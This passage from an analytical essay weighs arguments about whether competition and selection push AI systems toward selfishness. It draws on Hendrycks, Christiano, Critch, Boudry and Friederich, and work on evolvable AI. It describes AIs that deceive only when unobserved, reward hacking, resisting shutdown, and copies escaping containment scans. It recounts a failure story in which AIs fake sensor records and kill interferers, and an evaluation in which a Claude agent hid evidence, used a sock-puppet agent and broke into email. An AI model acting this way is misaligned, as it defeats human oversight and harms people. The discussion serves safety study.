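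In the last stage, AI systems design their successors. People then have little influence over the next generation, and the systems least bound by their original programming change fastest. Hendrycks thinks some might eventually edit their own values until they care only about spreading. Any system that still cared about something else would be at a disadvantage.

Having fewer constraints gives an AI an advantage only if others don't penalise it for the extra options. A company is liable for fraud by its AI purchasing agent, and suppliers may refuse to deal with an agent known for lying. An agent that cannot break the law could therefore be worth more than one that can. Hendrycks allows for this, since the unscrupulous AI he describes breaks the law only when the expected fines are smaller than the profits. By his argument, AI systems should be fairly law-abiding where courts and customers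 catch most offences. The argument is strongest for harms that are hard to detect or that fall on people who can't sue.

Hendrycks replies that detection fails against an intelligent system that knows when someone is watching. He compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road, so regulators ended up rewarding cars for passing the test rather than for having low emissions. Human societies have also punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's explanation that people with predatory inclinations usually don't act on them when they would be punished, so they have children and pass the inclinations on. If developers discard every AI that they catch deceiving them, they may likewise keep the ones that deceive only when they can get away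 with it.

This is probably the best reason in the paper to expect harmful traits to spread even though buyers dislike them. It assumes that some systems are already inclined to deceive and can tell a test from real use, and that developers can observe only behaviour. If developers could reliably see what a system was planning, a deceptive one could not hide its plans from them.

Hendrycks also offers a history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could read. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it was harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each stage the more capable method won, although people understood it less well. This is good evidence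 that buyers and researchers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, because people can ask a language model in plain English to do many things, which they could not do with Deep Blue.

### Why biological altruism might not protect people

Evolution also produces generosity. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind such behaviour would make AI systems kind to people. He thinks most would not, and that some would make matters worse.

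One mechanism is kin selection, in which animals help relatives who are likely to carry the same genes. In biologists' usual formula, evolution favours helping when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, is greater than the helper's loss. For full siblings, whose relatedness is one half, the benefit must be more than twice the loss. People and AI systems have no such kinship, so by this formula no benefit to people is large enough for selection to favour AI systems that help them. AI systems could be closely related to one another, though, so kin selection might lead them to favour each other over people, which would make it easier for misaligned AIs to coordinate.

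Reciprocity can also lead animals and people to help unrelated individuals, either expecting the favour to be returned or to gain a reputation for helpfulness. Hendrycks expects AI systems to cooperate with people on this basis only while people have something to offer. Humans cooperate with each other all the time but seldom with ravens, which can do little for them. He thinks that once AI systems are far more capable than people, they will cooperate among themselves and leave people out.

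Group selection has a similar weakness. Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members make sacrifices for one another may defeat a tribe of egoists, so evolution can favour loyalty within groups. But a mixed group of people and AIs will do better than a group of AIs alone only if the people contribute something. Loyalty within a group can also go along with cruelty to outsiders, as it does in chimpanzees, which cooperate with their own troop and attack others.

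Finally, Hendrycks considers whether more intelligent systems would discover that harming people is wrong. He argues that greater intelligence would protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can find them, if those truths are good for humans, and if AIs act on them. He doubts that anyone should rely on all three conditions holding. For example, an AI that aimed to maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

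The points about kinship and group loyalty are reasonably convincing. The argument about reciprocity depends on when people stop being useful to AI systems, and people may still be useful after AI can do every job better than they can. They own the computers, supply the electricity and decide which models to copy. As long as they do, an AI that pleases people spreads. As Butler saw, this would no longer hold once machines could reproduce by themselves.

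### What Hendrycks proposes

Hendrycks doesn't think any single measure would be enough. He compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so one slice may stop a danger that gets through another.

The first safeguard is to train AIs on better objectives. A poorly chosen objective can reward the wrong behaviour. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle through the same three targets and collect points instead of finishing the race. Even a well-chosen objective can go too far if it includes only one moral outlook, so Hendrycks suggests a simulated "moral parliament". Someone who puts 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 30 per cent each in Kantian ethics and virtue ethics would give each outlook a matching share of delegates, who would bargain and vote on what the AI should do.

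An AI might behave well only during training, so Hendrycks also wants safeguards inside it. An "artificial conscience", a separate module, would check each action the AI considered and block the immoral ones. Researchers would also try to read the AI's inner workings, perhaps with help from other AIs. Hendrycks warns that even a perfect lie detector could fail, because an AI might come to believe that its dangerous plan was safe and report this belief honestly. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved this kind of self-deception because it made them better at deceiving others.

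Finally, Hendrycks proposes institutions to manage conflicts among AIs, because even a system with a perfect objective may not achieve it when other systems have conflicting goals. Similarly, in 2010 one American government agency urged people to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. Hendrycks suggests government regulation and what he calls an "AI Leviathan", an idea that draws on groups in which cooperative members band together to restrain anyone who exploits the rest.

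The institutional measures matter most. An artificial conscience makes an AI safer, but if it also reduces profits, Hendrycks's argument implies that systems without one will spread faster. In a competitive market, a conscience would protect people only if it barely reduced profits or if everyone had to install it. Hendrycks acknowledges that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition, and therefore the selection.

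### Breeders and ecosystems

In Hendrycks's account, ordinary market competition is enough to start the process. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a more conditional version of the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, they use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may emerge soon from current trends.

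The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people choose what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. Developers who generate many versions of a prompt, keep the best and vary those again act as breeders. In an *ecosystem* scenario, nobody sets the standard. Systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common. The distinction helps separate the two claims in Hendrycks's argument, because selection acts in both scenarios but clearly tends to produce selfishness only in the ecosystem scenario.

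Müller and colleagues don't regard breeding as safe, however. Farmers have bred cows for more milk and sugar beet for more sugar, and neither trait helps the organism reproduce outside the farmer's control. But developers breed AI for intelligence, which could make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

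Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue that rare catastrophic failures may go unnoticed in testing, because people can evaluate complex systems only by what they do. They make this argument in *Reply to Boudry*, a later response to Boudry's view that human breeders will keep AI obedient. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a developer who runs ten thousand tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about once a day. This is a serious problem for any safety test, but it doesn't depend on evolution, since a model that engineers designed by hand could fail just as rarely and badly.

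### What evolved in Tierra

Computer scientists have run small digital ecosystems for decades. The best known is Tierra, built by the ecologist Tom Ray. Its organisms were short programs that copied themselves inside the computer's memory. Occasional copying errors supplied variation, and the programs competed for memory and processing time. Each program had its own block of memory that others could not write over. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* notes that selection in Tierra rewarded only fast self-replication.

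Programs soon became shorter, because a short program takes less time to copy. Some then lost the instructions for copying themselves and ran their neighbours' instead. Ray hadn't designed these parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that other programs then evolved resistance, and that some became hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites. Programs also began to exchange pieces of code, in a primitive form of sex, and some began to cooperate.

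Parasites have also evolved in simulations other than Tierra. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes simulations that started with a hand-designed program that copied others and occasionally made mistakes. Short parasites appeared almost immediately. In response, the copying programs became shorter too and evolved a way to slow replication, which reduced the parasites' advantage. In such models, parasites tend to drive the whole population to extinction unless something, such as physical distance, keeps groups apart.

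These experiments strongly support the claim that selection can produce exploitation without anyone intending it, even among programs far too simple to have intentions. But the results depended on the rules of the simulated worlds. Tierra's programs had no customers or work to do, so a program gained nothing by being useful to Ray. AI systems that must please a buyer before they spread face different selection pressures, at least until they can spread without one.

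### Why AI agents might be moving towards an ecosystem

*Evolvable AI* argues that some current methods are already "edging closer" to an ecosystem. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of AI agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version can do anything interesting. The agents write code, so improving their coding also improves their ability to produce the next generation. Boudry objects that people still choose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. He is right about that, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is better evidence that AI can supply its own variation than that people no longer control selection.

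The case is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and share. Developers often modify them with small add-on files called adapters, or merge two models into one. Müller and colleagues think these adapters and merges should be treated as genetic material, because they carry traits from one model to another. Even if the original developer selected for obedience, a social media platform may later select for whatever holds users' attention, and a criminal may select for skill at breaking into computers. No single person or company controls the whole selection process, although a person still chooses at each step.

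AI could also evolve faster than most organisms. It can pass on what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms their parent developed through work. It can also borrow from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria, which can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from different lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. A language model might work out what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides it.

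Control over copying would be the last human role to disappear. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They say that this copying is not yet a result of evolution but would allow an ecosystem to begin. But the copies would also have to keep running on computers that somebody pays for, and go on making copies that differ in ways that affect their survival.

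Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking for the whole evolutionary cycle. Regulators would ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its memory or code persist in its successors, what produces those changes, and what favours some versions over others. They would also ask whether the system can reach the internet, cloud computers or other resources. Norland's purchasing agent would meet most of these criteria. Its versions differ, later ones inherit the weights of earlier ones, and those with high savings survive. But the software firm makes all the copies, so the lineage would end if the firm stopped. This is the main practical difference between the agent and a program in Tierra.

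### Why imperfect containment could breed escape

If AI systems began to reproduce on their own, people would try to delete them. *Evolvable AI* warns that this could select for systems that are harder to delete, much as antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria. Any control that isn't completely effective gives the greatest advantage to the systems that can evade it.

Suppose a million copies of an AI are running on stolen computers, and ten of them can hide from security scans. Each scan removes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. After one scan about a thousand ordinary copies remain, and after two scans about one. The scans have removed nearly all the copies, but ten of the eleven left can evade them. If the remaining copies multiply, the scans will miss almost all of the next population.

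These figures also give defenders a reason to follow up with a second method of finding copies, such as watching for unexplained electricity use, because ten copies are much easier to deal with that way than a million. Similarly, doctors combine drugs against tuberculosis because a bacterium that resists one drug will rarely resist all of them. Containment is most likely to select for copies that can escape when defenders repeat a single method and leave the survivors time to recover.

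The authors don't think such systems would have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. They argue that people and AI systems share resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert something that people need to live. Rabies shows that a simple replicator can do harm, but it hasn't displaced mammals, so the comparison doesn't adequately support the step from harm to replacement.

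Their main recommendation, based on the antibiotic analogy, is to keep reproduction under central human control. Because partial control encourages escape, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". An earlier paper, *Robot Evolution*, similarly proposed that robots reproduce only in a few special centres, where people could limit their numbers, test the offspring before release and stop the process with a kill switch.

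Complete control over copying would be fairly practical for robots, which need factories. But AI models are files, and people around the world have already downloaded many of them, so controlling their copying would require monitoring a vast number of computers. It would also give whoever ran the system a great deal of power. Rana and Singh propose more modest rules for powerful agents. Developers would keep records of each lineage and make every version revocable, and no agent could rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. By their own reasoning, such partial measures would favour any system that evaded them. But the measures would also leave fewer systems able to reproduce, and a small population gives selection much less variation to act on than a large one.

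## The case that aligned AI lets careful owners keep up

In the comments beneath Critch's post, Christiano asked at what point the companies in the Production Web start to harm anyone. A company whose AI is trying to do what the shareholders want can automate every job, trade with other automated companies at full speed and produce as cheaply as any of them. It can then pay out or spend its profit as the shareholders ask. Christiano agreed that competition would make such companies produce and invest a great deal, but he didn't see why it would also determine what happens to the proceeds. He called the shareholders' poor outcome the main mystery of Critch's story.

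Davidson later argued that owners could give up daily control and still keep the profits. Christiano goes further in his reply, arguing that an aligned AI does roughly what its owners would have told it to do, even without supervision. If Norland's purchasing agent refuses on its own the orders the founder would have refused, the company can stop requiring the manager's signature, pay the same prices as its rival and still avoid the bad orders.

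However, the founder's standards still cost money when the AI is aligned. A foundry that treats its workers well may charge more, and an agent that shares the founder's concern will pay the higher price. Christiano's reply is strongest for things owners can buy after they have made their money, such as a hospital or an early retirement, and weaker for concerns about how they make it, because a rival without those concerns has lower costs from the start.

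### Copying whatever strategy wins

Christiano had stated the general form of this reply in 2019 and called it the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, ignore it, and then follow the same strategy as if moving second. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so the first player would always win too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof shows that the first player can do at least as well as the second by copying, without showing how to play well.

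Christiano's assumption is roughly that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain lasting influence over the future, people with similar resources and aligned AI could do something comparable and gain about as much. If unaligned AI held 1 per cent of the world's resources and people held the rest, people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and each group could invest and build as the AI does. By symmetry, people should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. They wouldn't have to know in advance what they wanted the influence for, because an owner could ask an AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

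In the same way, a careful owner with aligned AI could copy a careless owner's methods. Christiano allowed several exceptions, some in 2019 and others in later discussion:

- *Alignment fails.* Copying requires an AI that is about as capable as the rival's and works for its owner. If only unaligned systems are that capable, people have nothing to copy with.
- *People are fragile.* An AI could threaten to release a plague or ruin the air. People couldn't make the same threat against something that doesn't breathe.
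- *People want to enjoy their wealth now.* An AI that cares only about the distant future can invest what people spend. Christiano expected this to give it a one-time advantage.
- *Some people don't try.* They may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time.
- *Bargaining breaks down.* An aligned AI isn't automatically good at reaching agreements, and war or insecure property rights can destroy what careful owners have built up.

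The computer engineer Wei Dai thought the assumption also hid a conflict between control and success. He argued that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will lose to one that has no such owner, and that an AI limited to plans its owner can understand can't copy more complicated strategies. Christiano replied that the AI should serve what its owner would want after careful thought, which includes staying in control. He didn't have in mind narrow instructions, such as starting a car company because cars seem profitable.

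Dai pointed out that an AI of this kind might resist being switched off if it concluded that its owner, after careful thought, would want it to keep running. Christiano expected an AI with a good understanding of people to be right on average in such judgments. An owner who isn't satisfied with that will want an off switch that always works and plans a person can check, and checking takes time. Some of the overhead may therefore remain even when alignment is fairly good.

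Another worry is that good values may be an inherent disadvantage in competition, even after people have solved the technical problem of alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for such disadvantages in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, from July 2025. The competitor to fear is one with "locust-like" values, which pursues growth for its own sake and spends nothing on anything else. How serious this threat is depends on how much slower everyone else grows.

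### How quickly careful owners would fall behind

Christiano thought the locusts would win very slowly. In his example, the average person saves 99 per cent and he saves 95 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, his share of the world "will have fallen by about half".

He didn't show the calculation, and the answer depends on how saving affects growth. One possibility is that people consume part of their wealth once each time it doubles. The economy needs about 13.3 doublings to grow 10,000-fold, and at each of them Christiano keeps 95 units where the average person keeps 99. His share falls to

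(0.95 / 0.99)^13.3 ≈ 0.58,

or about 58 per cent of what it was. Alternatively, wealth may grow continuously at a rate proportional to the share that people save. While the average fortune grows 10,000-fold, Christiano's then grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), which is about 6,900. His share falls to about 69 per cent of what it was. Both results are milder than "about half", so the arithmetic supports his point slightly better than his own summary of it.

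The loss is small because 95 per cent is close to 99 per cent. By the second method, someone who saved only 50 per cent would become about 105 times richer but keep only 1 per cent of their original share. Christiano expected that keeping people safe and as comfortable as they are now would take a very small part of a much larger economy. He added that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that war typically takes people's wealth much faster than a difference in saving does.

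Companies could diverge faster than savers, because oversight may affect how quickly they grow. To take invented figures, suppose careful companies have 90 per cent of a market and grow by 10 per cent a quarter. They start nine times as large as the careless companies. If the careless ones grow by 12 per cent a quarter, the two groups are level when (1.12/1.10)^n = 9, which takes about 122 quarters. A larger gap shortens this considerably:

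| Careless companies' growth per quarter | Time until the groups are level | Careful companies' share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | about 30 years | 81% |
| 15% | about 12 years | 60% |
| 20% | about 6 years | 22% |
| 30% | just over 3 years | 1% |

With the smallest gap, a country has decades to pass laws or improve its alignment methods, but with the largest, careful companies lose their majority within a typical parliamentary term. Competition could therefore be a minor nuisance or an emergency, depending on the size of the gap, which neither side has measured.

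It also matters whether alignment sets owners back once or continually. If a company spends 5 per cent of its wealth on aligning its AI and then grows as fast as its rivals, it stays 5 per cent behind them. But if it has to pause for approval every day, it falls further behind every quarter.

### A careless culture inside a careful one

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He disagreed about the early years of powerful AI, when he thought a small advantage could decide which practices spread. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A subculture of A, called A′, begins to put efficient business ahead of those values, but so gradually that the leaders of A and B never meet to restrain it. A′ builds fully automated companies, which make A more productive than B, and A starts to dominate or threaten B. By then A's leaders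 have little power over A′. B responds by letting a similar subculture grow within it.

In this example, the AI systems obey the members of A′ throughout. The drift comes from a change in the principals, as it did when Norland's founder sold the company. Critch thought that the people who gained power this way would eventually lose control of their own existence too.

Christiano asked why A′ would outcompete B, since people who care about human welfare can also invest their money to have more influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence might be to invest in A′ or copy it, which would spread A′'s way of working. Christiano accepted that A′ would have an advantage once this was happening, but asked what had made it worth copying in the first place. Critch added that groups with simple, uniform values may coordinate better than those that have to balance many.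 The two then disagreed about whether production systems in rival countries would cooperate.

Christiano has the stronger argument here, because the example assumes that neglecting human values makes a culture more productive, which is what he was asking Critch to show. Critch's account of a company board is more specific about where the advantage might come from. At first, the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive and corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to do without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board wants to keep up with its rivals and tells it to go ahead anyway.

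Christiano considered such an AI misaligned from the start. It keeps the board happy day to day while moving further from what the board really wants, which he called "a paradigm example of being misaligned". If an AI returns its owner's property only because somebody checks every day, better alignment is the obvious remedy.

Part of the disagreement is about whether alignment is a matter of degree. Critch thought it was, and warned against treating a number very close to 1 as exactly 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. This is a good reason for caution about systems that make millions of decisions, but the multiplication applies only if each small error makes later decisions worse and nothing corrects it. An AI that notices and reports its errors would not drift in this way.

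Another participant in the discussion suggested that the difference might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI looks nearly aligned, and competition is to blame for removing an easy safeguard. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the AI, the system looks badly misaligned, and the board was relying on constant repairs. The suggestion is useful because companies could measure the time and staff their checks require.

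### What an honest adviser can and can't do

Christiano also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where the company was heading. Its goals would match the board's, so a catastrophe for people would be a failure by its own standards, and it would have good reason to ask for help. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to work too fast for such conversations. That answer is weak, because an AI that can run a company can also write a warning without slowing the company down. Governments would have similar AI advisers, and the researcher Carl Shulman thought that leaders who knew they were about to die would be strongly motivated to coordinate.

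A warning may still change nothing if no single principal can stop the process. Suppose Norland and the other nineteen pump makers each earn 10 million a year while they all require signatures. A company that drops the signature while the others keep it earns 12 million. If all twenty drop it, careless buying and the drained aquifer cut each company's profit to 6 million, but a company that kept it while the others dropped it would earn only 4 million. An honest adviser can show Norland's founder these figures, but it must also report that dropping the signature adds 2 million to Norland's profit whatever the others do.

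The adviser's warning therefore helps mainly by making an agreement possible. The adviser could propose terms to the other nineteen companies, draft the contract and work out how to detect cheating. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought that owners could also ask their aligned AIs to design systems that are better at cooperating. She added that an AI would have reason to make itself more cooperative if it assigned even a small probability to its peers doing the same. But antitrust law may get in the way. Critch mentioned it as one cause of failed bargaining, and twenty competitors who agreed to slow down their purchasing could well attract a regulator's attention.

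AI advisers can also be honest but wrong. In a variation on Critch's war story, a commenter imagined military AIs that were mostly aligned but poor at bargaining. In this scenario, the AIs recommend hair-trigger threats, sincerely persuade their leaders that this is safe, and start a war that nobody can stop in time. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so bad at predicting the result. The commenter replied that leaders who had seen an AI do well in many other fields might wrongly trust it in this one.

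### A story in which the AI systems really are misaligned

Shortly after Critch's post, Christiano published his own story about a catastrophe, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). *Outer alignment* means setting a training objective that reflects what people actually want. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder, and society more competent, than Christiano expected.

AI systems begin to run factories, manage investments and design other AI systems. Soon people can't judge the designs, so they judge the results, such as whether their account balances rise and whether their cities survive war games. Some early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue, and drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the city's communications to hide the loss.

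People respond sensibly by penalising an AI whenever a good result turns out to be a fraud, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. Governments regulate drones and sign treaties. Nobody understands the new rules in detail, but they seem to work because people aren't dying. Meanwhile, training has taught the AI systems to make sure that no trouble is ever reported. Eventually they break into the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the records with false ones that always show good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

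In this story too, competition discourages people from shutting down the new factories while experts work out what is going on, though for a time they still could. Their AI systems accurately forecast that if the United States did this without China, it would become militarily irrelevant. The United States also strongly prefers safeguards that don't make it less competitive. The accurate forecast doesn't help, because neither country can safely stop alone.

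But the machines ultimately destroy people because of a goal acquired in training. When readers asked, Christiano said that every machine in the story was misaligned, and that the story wasn't about helpful machines thwarted by how they interacted. In Critch's story, by contrast, each part of the system is supposed to serve its owner well enough that the owner keeps using it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought that each story required both misalignment and a failure to coordinate, and would become implausible if people solved either problem. Critch agreed. If Shah is right, the stories are poor evidence about which failure matters more.

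### How large the overhead is, and how long it lasts

Christiano's reply assumes that alignment works, and by late 2026 he was warning publicly that it might not. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that September, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same statement, gives his reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions, teaches it to get as much reward as possible. A model might therefore undermine human control and hide what it has done. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that this risk was more than theoretical.

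In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems pursuing goals when nobody, including the American president, can stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

One of his examples came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes how a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. The example supports Christiano's view that training for high scores can produce a system that works against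 people, although competition among owners played no direct part. No owner could safely leave such a system unsupervised.

For now, a careful owner can't buy the AI that Christiano's reply requires. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Until a better one exists, a careful developer has to slow down, which is the kind of overhead Critch worried about. Poor security makes the careful developer's position worse. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that if the leading laboratories later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. He thought fixing their security would take months, possibly six to twelve.

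This is consistent with what he told Critch in 2021, that the overhead of achieving human values was extremely low unless alignment itself turned out to be hard. They disagree mainly about how large the overhead of alignment is and how long it lasts. In the market with invented figures, suppose careless companies grow by 30 per cent a quarter and careful ones by 10 per cent, until better alignment lets both grow equally fast. If that takes two years, the careful companies still have about 70 per cent of the market. If it takes five years, they have about 24 per cent. If the gap in quarterly growth were only two percentage points, their share would take more than eighteen years to fall to 70 per cent.

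Christiano therefore thought that work on aligning single systems with their owners was the easiest way to reduce the overhead. Critch expected much of the overhead to remain even if that work succeeded, because competing boards and governments would still have to reach agreements with one another.

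## The case that human choice keeps AI systems obedient

Christiano's reply depends on researchers building a capable AI that works for its owner. Another reply is that people will select for obedience, because developers decide which versions to keep, customers decide which to buy, and neither has much use for a system that disobeys. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this point against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfish systems will therefore win.

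They compare AI to farm animals and pets. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By the same test, AI is *domesticated* if people control its copying and *feral* if it copies itself without that control. Domestication can also be partial, as with house cats, which live with people but most of which choose their own mates.

### Degrees of natural selection

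Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and very different processes can meet them. To distinguish these processes, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 to place each evolving population in a *Darwinian space*, whose dimensions measure how closely it resembles a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is the accuracy of copying, which should be high but leave room for mutations. Another is whether small changes usually make small differences to success, so that a population can improve step by step. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow at one another's expense but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without mutating.

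Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from a textbook case of natural selection, for four reasons. Engineers direct the variation, because they have some idea what a change will do before they make it, much as aircraft designers use aerodynamics. They can redesign a system from scratch, while a species mostly changes in small steps. Companies copy features from competitors and share code, so the lineages of AI systems mix. And people with some foresight select which systems survive.

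Directed variation, redesign and borrowing are not very reassuring by themselves. If a harmful trait sells, an engineer who can predict the effect of a change may reach that trait faster than random mutation would. Boudry and Friederich think selection matters more than the source of variation. Even if changes to AI systems were random, the people choosing among them would determine which lasted. Boudry and Friederich's case therefore depends on what those people want and how much they can see.

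### Wild animals and dogs

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which covers dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, to show that natural selection acts on AI. He then predicts the result from what evolution usually produces in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it is crucial to which traits will spread.

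Dogs are the main example. People have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and dogs that attacked people have often been killed or prevented from breeding. The dogs varied, passed on their traits and left different numbers of offspring, so they met all of Lewontin's conditions. Selection was severe, but it produced the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have also produced vicious dogs when they wanted them.

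Companies control the reproduction of AI systems in a similar way. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other language models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that systems even slightly better at serving people will multiply, and that systems that don't do what people want will die out.

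Someone could still call an obedient AI selfish because its obedience gets it copied, just as someone could say that a cocker spaniel's genes "manipulate" breeders by giving the dog floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich accept such talk but consider it pointless, since breeders' liking for floppy ears already explains why spaniels have them. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's broad use of "selfish".

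Besides drawing the analogy with wild animals, Hendrycks argues that developers who discard every AI they catch deceiving them may keep the ones that deceive only when they can get away with it. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI that was already selfish, and understood how people were selecting it, would try to hide its motives. But they object that the argument assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would also have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers ever responding effectively.

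The circularity objection succeeds against Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from, but training could still produce some deceptive systems in another way, and selection could then preserve them. How easily breeders could prevent this depends on what they can detect. Suppose again that purchasing agents which bluff spread 10 per cent faster than honest ones with each round of retraining. Deleting one bluffing agent in eleven each round would cancel that advantage, because 1.10 × 10/11 = 1. If the software firm catches and deletes more than that, the bluffers' share declines. A breeder therefore needn't be especially vigilant if every bluffer is equally likely to be caught. But if a few agents bluff only when nobody is checking, the firm will delete the other bluffers and keep these.

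Boudry and Friederich leave aside catastrophes in which deception appears without building up gradually over generations, because natural selection would not be the cause. They acknowledge that this distinction would be little comfort to the victims.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Even when people choose AI systems deliberately, competition may lead them to choose badly. Boudry and Friederich test this worry on two older dangerous technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Engineers learned more, governments regulated, and passengers cared about safety, so a careless airline could lose its customers. The bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

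Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste. Early critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not make a powerful technology more dangerous, provided that consumers, regulation and liability law favour safety.

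That condition is difficult to meet in many of the cases that worry Critch, because customers' preferences protect customers much better than they protect anyone else. Airline passengers have an obvious reason to avoid careless airlines, since they are on the plane. But the people who buy Norland's pumps don't live in the valley where its suppliers drained the aquifer, and they may never hear about the damage.

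The nuclear example shows the effect of laws more than of buyers' choices. Boudry and Friederich mention that some analysts think nuclear regulation has become excessive and has significantly held the industry back. If they are right, governments made every operator follow safety rules that were a large competitive disadvantage. An AI company could avoid such rules more easily than a power company, which usually has to build its reactors fairly near its customers.

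Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences between nuclear reactors and AI. Regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood ways for a reactor to fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas a general AI can fail in many more ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand large AI models. They reply that people will test AI in many ways because it has many uses. They add that breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA, although their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. They conclude that these differences may make AI harder to regulate but don't particularly favor selfish systems.

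People who make this case don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army might select AI systems for their ability to kill, and those systems would still be domesticated as long as people controlled their reproduction. Fighting dogs are domesticated too, and some are dangerous even to their owners.

Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about feral AI. They expect that AI systems would seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Such a contest could start by accident, or somebody could start it on purpose. Intelligent feral systems might instead plan their own successors, and then their evolution would no longer be blind. But that would help people only if the systems planned with people's interests in mind.

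### The exchange of 2026

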